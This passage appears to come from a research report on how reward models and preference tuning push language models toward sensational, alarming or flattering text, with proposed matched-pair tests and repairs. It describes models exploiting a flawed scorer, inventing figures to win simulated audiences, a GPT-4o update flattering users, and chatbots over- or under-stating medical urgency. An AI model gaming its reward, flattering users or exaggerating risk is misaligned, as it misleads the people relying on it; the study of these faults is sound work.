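In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) built an early system explicitly designed to write dramatic headlines. They trained a scorer to distinguish about 170,000 headlines that had drawn many comments on the Chinese site Tencent News from headlines written by a summarizing program. They then used its score, between 0 and 1, as the reward for a program that wrote headlines.

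The scorer's ratings matched people's judgments of whether a headline was sensational only 65% of the time, and garbled text could easily score high. One generated headline about design principles for wearable devices scored 0.99996 even though it ended in the words "this message message pity introduction".

To prevent this, the researchers combined the reward with imitation of real headlines:

loss = (1 − s) × reward loss + s × imitation loss

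Here s is the scorer's rating of the real headline for the same article. The program mostly learned to imitate the real headline when it was already sensational, and learned more from the reward when it was dull.

Ten people then judged headlines for 50 articles. They called 42.6% of the summarizing program's headlines sensational before tuning and 60.8% after, and found both sets about equally fluent. For a story about a faulty camera, the summarizing program wrote a headline about the Nikon D600 producing black spots, and the tuned version began with "In Serious Trouble!" Tuning also added questions, large numbers or phrases such as "this is crazy" to other headlines.

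This shows that a learned reward can make text more dramatic, but not that a reward based on comment counts alone would favor drama. The scorer could have learned to recognize human writing, since all its unsensational examples were machine-generated. When Xu and colleagues trained another scorer to distinguish headlines with many comments from those with few, it was less accurate, at 60%.

People also called 57.8% of the human-written headlines sensational, about the same as the tuned program's 60.8%. The difference could be due to chance. Tuning seems to have restored drama that summarizing had removed.

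### How "shocking" spread

Tong Wang and K. Sudhir of the Yale School of Management led a more direct test of how learning from clicks affects a model. They used more than 23,000 headlines that Upworthy had tested, according to ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks “Why” Writes Better Headlines*. *From What Works to Why It Works*, which describes the same method, reports that ordinary tuning on the test results raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. The headlines also became more hyperbolic, with a less varied vocabulary.

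This rise multiplies the odds of using the word by about 110. In the formula for the ideal tuned model, that requires a reward gap of 4.7 × β. If β was 0.1, the gap was 0.47, and a headline with "shocking" would have to beat one without it about 62% of the time. If β was 0.05, it would have to win about 56% of the time. Real tuning can go further than the formula predicts. So a moderate preference among Upworthy's readers could have turned a rare word into one that appeared in nearly half the headlines.

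The evidence for that preference may have been limited. If Upworthy's own headlines used the word about as often as the untuned model did, only about 160 of them contained it. As in the experiments with lists, a few examples can have a large effect when the rest of the data contains little information about a feature.

The word "shocking" signals drama more than negativity, since a headline can also describe an act of kindness as shocking. The reported results don't include the headlines' overall sentiment, so they don't show whether the tuned model also presented stories more negatively.

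Wang and Sudhir's team suspected that the model was copying successful headlines without learning why they worked. They gave another language model small batches of winning and losing headlines and asked it to explain why the winners did better, for example because they left a question open or focused on one person. They tested each explanation on the rest of the training data, kept the best set, and supplied it to the headline-writing model during tuning. The explanations were meant to control the direction in which tuning moved the model, while β limits how far it moves.

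About 150 people then compared the results. ScienceBlog reports that they chose the headline from the model taught with explanations 44% of the time, while the click-tuned headlines and Upworthy's originals were each chosen about 30% of the time. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports a smaller lead, 38% against 31.5% for ordinary tuning, perhaps because the figures come from different versions of the work.

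People liked the click-tuned headlines no better than the originals, a result that matters more to the question of whether reward models inherit a taste for drama. Participants described the click-tuned headlines as catchy but suspicious, much as people seeking trustworthy news tended to see negative headlines as manipulative. If raters had compared these headlines, a reward model trained on their choices would probably not have learned to favor "shocking" so strongly. But nobody seems to have tested the generated headlines on a live site, so we don't know whether they would have drawn more clicks.

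In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) treat clickbait as an exaggeration of legitimate techniques. They consider emotion in a headline legitimate if it draws attention to something moving in the story, and clickbait if it stirs up fear, outrage or excitement out of proportion to the facts. This is close to the distinction between warranted and unwarranted alarm.

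One of their examples suggests that language models readily use the word "shocking" even without training on clicks. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite a headline about the US debt limit so that it withheld details but added no facts. It wrote that the White House budget chief "reveals shocking delay in debt limit". A model that already associates this word with clickbait needs only a little training on clicks to overuse it.

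### Tuning on a simulated audience

The most widely quoted figures come from *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained models to win over customers, voters and social media users. The audience was AI models playing characters. In the social media task, a model read a news article and wrote two posts about it. GPT-4o mini then played 20 characters, one of them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character gave its thoughts on both posts and chose one to "like".

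El and Zou trained two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what each character thought of the two messages. They instructed the models to get as many likes or votes as possible while staying faithful to the source.

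After the models were trained, another model, GPT-4o, checked 1,024 new messages for each task. The table shows how often the trained models beat their untrained versions with the simulated audience, and what GPT-4o found.

| Model and training | Wins on social media | Posts with invented figures | Wins in elections | Speeches with populist language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.7% | – | 26.7% |
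| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 4.0% | 52.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.8% | 53.0% | 29.9% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.8% | – | 23.0% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.6% | 54.2% | 24.5% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.5% | 54.9% | 25.0% |

The paper's headline result, a 7.5% gain in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation, is for Qwen trained with text feedback. That model won 57.5% of comparisons, 7.5 points more than an even split. Its disinformation rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. Llama's disinformation rate fell under both training methods.

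"Disinformation" here means any number that isn't in the source. For example, an article about a bombing in Pakistan said at least 78 people had died, and a model trained with text feedback wrote that 80 had. An invented higher death toll makes a story more alarming, but the check would also have caught an invented lower one, so it is a poor measure of how alarming the model's writing is.

Populist language is closer to drama as defined earlier, because it emphasizes conflict and blame. The check searched for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". In one example, an untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions denounced the "radical progressive left's assault" on the Constitution.

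The largest increase in populist language was 12.5%, from 26.7% to 30.0% of speeches, in the Qwen model, which gained only 2.4 points in votes. The paper's summary pairs this increase with a 4.9-point gain in votes, but that gain came from the Llama model, which used populist language 8.5% more often.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language rose again for both models and both methods, by 14% to 25%. Invented numbers in social media posts became more common in only one of the four cases. The increase in populist language, with its conflict and blame, is therefore more dependable than the increase in invented numbers, though smaller.

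### How far a simulated audience can stand in for people

El and Zou checked one of their results on real people by showing 38 participants pairs of product descriptions and asking which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% success rate with the simulated customers. El and Zou didn't run a similar check for campaign speeches or social media posts, so we don't know whether real voters would have rewarded the populist language.

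Other research gives mixed support for such simulations. Jung and An cite a review of more than 100 studies, which found that simulations often predict the direction of an effect correctly but are much less reliable about its size. They also tested AI-written characters on Upworthy's headlines, and the best version picked the winner in 71% of pairs. That is well above chance, but some of the wrong picks could easily come from a systematic error like the one about question marks. A model trained against a simulated audience can learn to exploit such errors, as Xu and colleagues' program exploited its scorer.

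The social media audience also could not check the posts for false claims, because the characters saw only the two posts, not the article. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalize made-up claims.

The experiment may reveal as much about rater approval as about attention. The characters read two complete texts, gave reasons and chose one, which is much closer to a rater's comparison than to a click on a headline. If so, the result suggests that preference labels from an AI judge could reward conflict and blame in political writing.

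### Models choosing posts for other people

Some platforms now use language models to choose what people see. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) notes that X's model Grok was ranking users' feeds by November 2025. The paper's own experiment used GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model repeatedly received 100 posts from Twitter, Bluesky or Reddit, without like counts or authors' names, and picked the top ten.

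The researchers tried six instructions and used software to compare the chosen posts with the full set. The table shows the average difference for two of them. Polarization and toxicity range from 0 to 1, and sentiment ranges from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

| Measure | Told to pick engaging posts | Told to pick informative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization | +0.157 | +0.149 |
| Sentiment | −0.105 | +0.027 |
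| Toxicity | +0.095 | −0.087 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o mini all favored more polarized posts on average, even when told only to "Rank these posts". Asking for engaging posts also shifted their choices toward negative sentiment, more for Claude (−0.153) and Gemini (−0.134) than for GPT-4o mini (−0.027). For comparison, the sentiment of posts typically varied by about 0.5 around the average.

Part of this may reflect a preference for certain subjects. The models picked a higher share of posts about news and social issues than the full set contained, and a lower share about daily life. Posts about politics tend to be more polarized than posts about daily life, however the author writes them. The experiment can't show how the models would choose between a calm and an angry post about the same event.

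It also measures what models do when prompted, not what a trained reward would favor. The models may simply have predicted that negative posts get more reactions. That prediction could be wrong, since Talaga and colleagues found that negative news posts on Facebook received fewer reactions and comments than others.

The wording of the request made a large difference. The chosen posts were more positive when Pagan and colleagues asked for posts that would be "most popular/viral" than when they asked for those that would get the most "likes, shares, comments". Asking an AI judge which of two answers is more engaging might therefore produce labels that favor negative answers, while asking which is more informative might produce labels that slightly favor positive ones.

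These models can also rank heated posts highly even if their own writing is calm. A chatbot that calmly explains the risk from leftover rice might still put the most frightening article about food poisoning at the top of someone's feed.

### User ratings and flattery

Feedback from a chatbot's own users can instead push its tone toward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, a few days after releasing it. The new version had flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said in early May that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

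The company did not say the ratings were the only cause, so the episode is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. But it is a rare case of a developer publicly linking a change in a leading chatbot's tone to user feedback, and the change was mainly toward flattery rather than alarm.

This difference from the headline experiments makes sense. A headline has to make a stranger curious about something they haven't read, whereas a chatbot's answer goes to someone who has already asked a question and often hopes for a particular answer. A user who has just eaten rice left out overnight may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that tells them not to worry. A model trained on many such ratings could become too reassuring.

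Flattery can still add drama when a model agrees with a user who is already upset. OpenAI said that the withdrawn version had also fueled anger and reinforced negative emotions. It might have told someone furious with a landlord that the anger was justified, or someone convinced that the rice had poisoned them that they were right to be afraid. A test that averaged over all users could miss this effect, because excessive reassurance for some would offset excessive alarm for others.

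## How to test a reward model for unwarranted alarm, and what repairs achieve

One way to test a reward model for unwarranted alarm is to compare its scores on pairs of answers that differ only in how alarming they are. This is a proposal, not an established method, but it should take fairly few resources. The same pairs can help show where a preference for alarm came from and whether a repair has removed it.

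### Matched pairs

The test needs some questions about mild risks and some about serious ones. For each question, someone writes a calm answer and an alarming one, with the same facts, the same advice and about the same length.

| Situation | Calm answer | Alarming answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mild: reheating rice | It's best to refrigerate leftover rice within an hour and reheat it until it steams. Bacterial spores can survive cooking and multiply at room temperature, which occasionally makes people ill. | Leftover rice can poison you. Bacterial spores can survive cooking and breed at room temperature, occasionally making people ill. Refrigerate it within an hour and reheat it until it steams. |
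| Serious: a mole that has changed shape and bleeds | It's best to have a doctor look at the mole this week. A change in shape and bleeding can be signs of melanoma, a serious skin cancer. | This could be melanoma, a serious skin cancer. The change in shape and the bleeding are warning signs, so have a doctor look at it this week. |

The quantity of interest is the gap between the two scores:

Δ = r(alarming answer) − r(calm answer)

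In mild situations, a positive average Δ is the fault defined earlier. In serious situations, stronger wording is appropriate because a user might put off acting on a soft warning. A good reward model should therefore have a larger Δ for serious risks than for mild ones.

The scores below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Reward model | Mild: calm | Mild: alarming | Δ, mild | Serious: calm | Serious: alarming | Δ, serious |
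|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | +0.6 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| D | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Model A behaves as a developer would want. Model B rewards unwarranted alarm, but its scores also depend on how serious the risk is. Model C adds 0.4 points for alarm whatever the situation. Model D scores the calm answer higher even when the user may have cancer, which could do more harm than favoring alarm.

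Averaging over all the questions would be misleading because Model A's two gaps would cancel out, making it look the same as a reward model that ignored tone.

Since reward models use different scales, a fair comparison would divide each Δ by the typical spread of that model's scores for ordinary answers to a single question. The results should include the average Δ as well as the share of pairs in which the alarming answer wins, because even a tiny bonus for alarm could make the alarming answer win every pair.

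Someone also has to decide which risks are mild. Medicine is a good place to start because clinicians already sort cases by urgency, or triage them. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 clinician-written cases from 21 areas of medicine. Where experts disagree about a case, a tester could borrow a rule from *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), which counts a recommendation as too urgent only if it is above the most urgent acceptable level, and as not urgent enough only if it is below the least urgent acceptable level.

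### Controls

A language model can write the pairs cheaply. Reber and colleagues spent roughly $60 rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice. Rewriting twice cancels incidental changes, such as corrected typos, but only if the rewriter makes the same changes in both directions. That may not hold for alarm, because a rewriter might invent a risk when asked for more alarm and leave out a real one when asked for less. People who don't know the purpose of the test should therefore check that the facts and advice in each pair match, and discard any pairs that don't.

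The questions also need to involve a real risk. When Reber and colleagues asked for a negative version of a neutral sentence about folding clothes, "perfectly square" became "frustratingly square". A reward model may give such a phrase a lower score because it is odd rather than because it is negative.

It would be wise to use several rewriters, including people, because a tester who used only one could mistake the effect of that rewriter's style for the effect of alarm. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that the scores of five reward models depended slightly on how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4.

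Another control is to vary valence and arousal separately, with four versions of the same message:

| | Low arousal | High arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Badly stored rice makes some people ill. | Watch out! Badly stored rice makes some people ill! |
| Positive | Properly stored rice is safe to reheat. | Great news! Properly stored rice is safe to reheat! |

If both versions on the right score higher, the reward model favors excitement. If both negative versions score higher, it favors negativity. If only the "Watch out!" version scores higher, it favors something closer to alarm itself.

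The test should also ask raters for both the better and the worse answer. A vivid answer may catch a rater's eye so strongly that the rater picks it for both questions, which would show attention rather than approval. Reward models don't answer such questions directly, but some prompts can ask about good things and others about bad things. Christian and colleagues found that, for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models differed in the same direction whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. A preference like that can't come from judging which word answers the question.

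Fiction needs a separate analysis, because a proper taste for tense stories could otherwise look like a fault in factual answers.

Finally, the tester should check that the method can detect a known preference, for example by training one reward model on labels that always favor alarm. To test one of their own measures, Christian and colleagues similarly tuned a Gemma model to favor ten words about authority, then checked which of several measures best recovered those words.

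### How many pairs

Suppose raters really choose the alarming answer 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, using a test that would wrongly report a preference only 5% of the time if there were none, the number of pairs needed is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / 0.05² ≈ 780

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate, 0.84 from the 80% chance of success, and 0.05 is the difference between 55% and 50%. Mild and serious situations each need their own 780 pairs. Detecting a 53% preference would take about 2,200 pairs, compared with about 190 for a 60% preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people 100 pairs for each feature they studied. A test for alarm with that many pairs would reliably detect a preference only if people chose the alarming answer at least about 64% of the time.

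The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, so ten rewrites of one question about rice provide less evidence than ten different questions. A reward model may need fewer pairs than human raters do, because its scores show the size of each gap as well as its direction. If Δ typically varies by 1 point from pair to pair, about 200 pairs are enough to detect an average gap of 0.2.

### Where a preference came from

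To find the source of a preference, a researcher can test the same pairs of alarming and calm answers on human raters, the untuned base model, the reward model and the tuned model. Raters choose between the answers, the reward model scores them, and the researcher calculates the odds of the alarming answer over the calm one under the base and tuned models. According to the formula for the ideal tuned model, tuning should multiply these odds by exp(Δ/β). If they rise by much more, some other part of the training has probably contributed.

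The table shows what different explanations predict for mild situations.

| Explanation | Human raters | Untuned base model | Reward model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance from raters | Prefer the alarming answer | No lean toward alarm | Positive Δ, whichever base model the developer starts from | More alarming than the base model |
| Inheritance from pretraining | No preference, or prefer calm | Leans toward alarm | Positive Δ that varies with the base model | Alarming |
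| A false association in the labels | Prefer calm when only the tone differs | No lean toward alarm | Positive Δ | More alarming than the base model |
| Enlargement by tuning | Slightly prefer the alarming answer | Seldom writes alarming answers | Slightly positive Δ | Often writes alarming answers |

Tuning can enlarge a preference whatever its source, so enlargement can occur together with any of the others. It can also begin before tuning, in the reward model. If raters choose alarm 55% of the time, their choices imply a score gap of 0.2, so a reward model with a gap of 0.6 has already exaggerated their preference. This comparison is valid only if the reward model's scores predict ordinary choices at the right rates.

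The base model is the hardest of the four to interpret. It may assign a high probability to an alarming sentence because the wording is common on the internet, which isn't the same as a preference. If the developer built the reward model and the tuned model from different base models, the researcher needs to test both base models.

Swapping the tuning data between models separates the effects of pretraining and later training more directly. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tuned two pretrained models separately on each of two datasets, three times with different random seeds. It measured 32 biases in reasoning and decision-making, such as the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data, and the random seed mattered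 a little.

This makes inheritance from pretraining plausible for alarm too, but that study tuned models to imitate example answers rather than training reward models. Christian and colleagues' results are more relevant because they concern reward models. In an exploratory experiment, the difference between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma persisted even after training on 100,000 preferences. Neither study measured alarm.

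The choice of human raters also matters. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake in it. Likewise, someone worried about a mole may judge a warning differently than a paid rater would. Having both groups judge the pairs would show whether this happens.

### Removing a preference from a trained reward model

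If a reward model fails the test, the developer could retrain it or correct its scores. Fein and colleagues' method, mechanistic reward shaping, does the latter by changing the model's internal activity. After a reward model has processed an answer, its last layer holds a long list of numbers, h, from which it computes the score. The researchers average these lists over answers that have an unwanted feature and over answers that don't. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then remove that direction before the model computes its score:

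h′ = h − α(p · h)p

where α sets how much of it to remove, and α = 1 removes all of it.

The method worked well for simple biases. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that sounded certain, and adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The correction reduced this penalty, as well as length bias and, in several models, bias about the order of options. Applying all three corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

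The length correction also worked when the researchers used reward models to pick the best of 64 answers. The average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and accuracy on math problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The correction for certainty might also reduce unwarranted alarm, since alarming answers may score higher partly because they sound definite. A developer could check this by measuring Δ before and after the correction.

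But the method failed on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward models could otherwise get right, the models still favored the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce harmful agreement without reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

Unwarranted alarm is probably more like sycophancy than like length, because whether alarm is warranted depends on the question. Removing a general direction for alarm might lower Δ for the mole as much as for the rice. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it corrects for countable features, including exclamation marks and bold text, which can't show whether the danger is real.

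### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

A repair can do what it was meant to do and still make the tuned model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment in which researchers tuned a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted points for every token in an answer. They repeated the training with four random seeds for each penalty size.

| Measure | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
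|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expressed, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Tuning without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. A likely reason is that expressing doubt makes answers longer, and reward models tend to favor confident answers anyway.

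A penalty on alarm could have similar side effects. Tuning might lead the model to replace frightening words with blame or long lists of real but unlikely dangers, or make it too reassuring. These effects are guesses, but they are worth measuring.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a repair has removed a bias, moved it to another feature or gone too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The same repaired reward model can produce any of these results, depending on which language model the developer tunes with it. The matched-pair test uses a fixed set of answers, so a lower Δ after a repair is encouraging but doesn't prove that the repair removed the bias.

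To check a repair, the developer can examine what a model writes under the repaired reward. This can be done by tuning a model briefly or using best-of-n sampling, ideally with at least two different starting models, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy along with alarm. None of the 30 published works on such repairs that the paper reviews reported enough to show that it had removed a bias cleanly. One of the 30 was Fein and colleagues' own method, which improved the chosen answers with four reward models and made them worse with the fifth.

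### The cost of too much calm

The simplest repair is to subtract points from every alarming answer. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.6 would fix model B, whose gaps would become −0.2 for mild risks and +0.6 for serious ones. Model C's gaps would both become −0.2, so it would score the calm answer higher even for the mole. A uniform penalty can therefore work only if the reward model already distinguishes mild risks from serious ones.

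Penalizing negative words would be worse, because it would also penalize facts. If 90% of a model's answers about the bleeding mole mentioned cancer, and the developer subtracted 0.2 points from any answer containing that word, tuning with β = 0.1 would reduce the share to about 55%, all else equal.

Chatbots already both understate and overstate the urgency of medical problems. In the test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, the tool's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to seek an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that the tool's advice was also too urgent in 64.8% of the cases that people could safely have managed at home.

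This matters because people act on such advice. *CARE-Bench* cites a survey of people who used AI for health information, in which 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

Other studies suggest that reducing missed urgent cases often increases exaggeration of mild ones, and vice versa. In *AcuityBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the fewest urgent cases but often exaggerated mild ones, while GPT-5-mini exaggerated least but missed more. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found the same trade-off. It speculates that the training text may contain many stories of people getting worse, or that safety training may have made the models overcautious. If safety training is responsible, a chatbot could exaggerate danger even if neither the raters nor the pretrained model was biased toward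 alarm.

These studies measure how urgently a chatbot tells people to seek care, not how frightening its wording is. Test format can also distort the results. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* examines how multiple-choice questions contribute to apparent failures. Still, the studies show why a developer who reduces alarm should test emergency cases separately.

A more careful penalty would apply only where the fault occurs. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops tuning from making sycophancy more common. Adapted to alarm, it would be

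penalty = β × ln(M_alarming / M_calm)

where M is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's alarming or calm answers. The developer would subtract it from alarming answers to questions about mild risks only, and would set it to zero if the formula gave a negative number. If every alarming answer scores 0.2 points above every calm one, the penalty is 0.2, and the share of alarming answers stays where it was before tuning.

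This would leave warnings about serious risks alone, but it needs software that can recognize both alarming wording and mild risks. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model tuned against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's errors, and they did not test their penalty in training. The penalty also only prevents alarm from increasing, so a starting model that was already too alarming would remain so.

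### Teaching proportion

Developers could instead try to teach the reward model when alarm is appropriate. Swapping labels in bulk, or adding training pairs in which the alarming answer always loses, would teach it only to prefer calm. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses rewritten answers to make a reward model sensitive to what makes an answer good and insensitive to surface features. To apply this to alarm, developers could label the calm answer as better in the pairs about rice, and label a clear warning as better than a version rewritten to be weaker in the pairs about the mole.

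Guidelines for raters could have the same aim. Besides asking which answer is better, the developer could ask whether the wording of each is too calm, too alarming or about right for the risk. Raters would need the relevant facts beside the answers, since few know how often leftover rice makes people ill. This might not change their choices. In the PRISM data, the qualities people said they cared about did not predict which features of the wording they rewarded.

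A developer could test the new guideline by giving it to a random half of the raters. Detecting a drop from 55% to 50% in how often raters choose the alarming answer would take about 1,600 judgments from each half on mild risks alone. The guideline would have worked if raters chose the alarming answer less often for mild risks but not for serious ones. If the rate fell for both, they would have learned only to prefer calmer answers.
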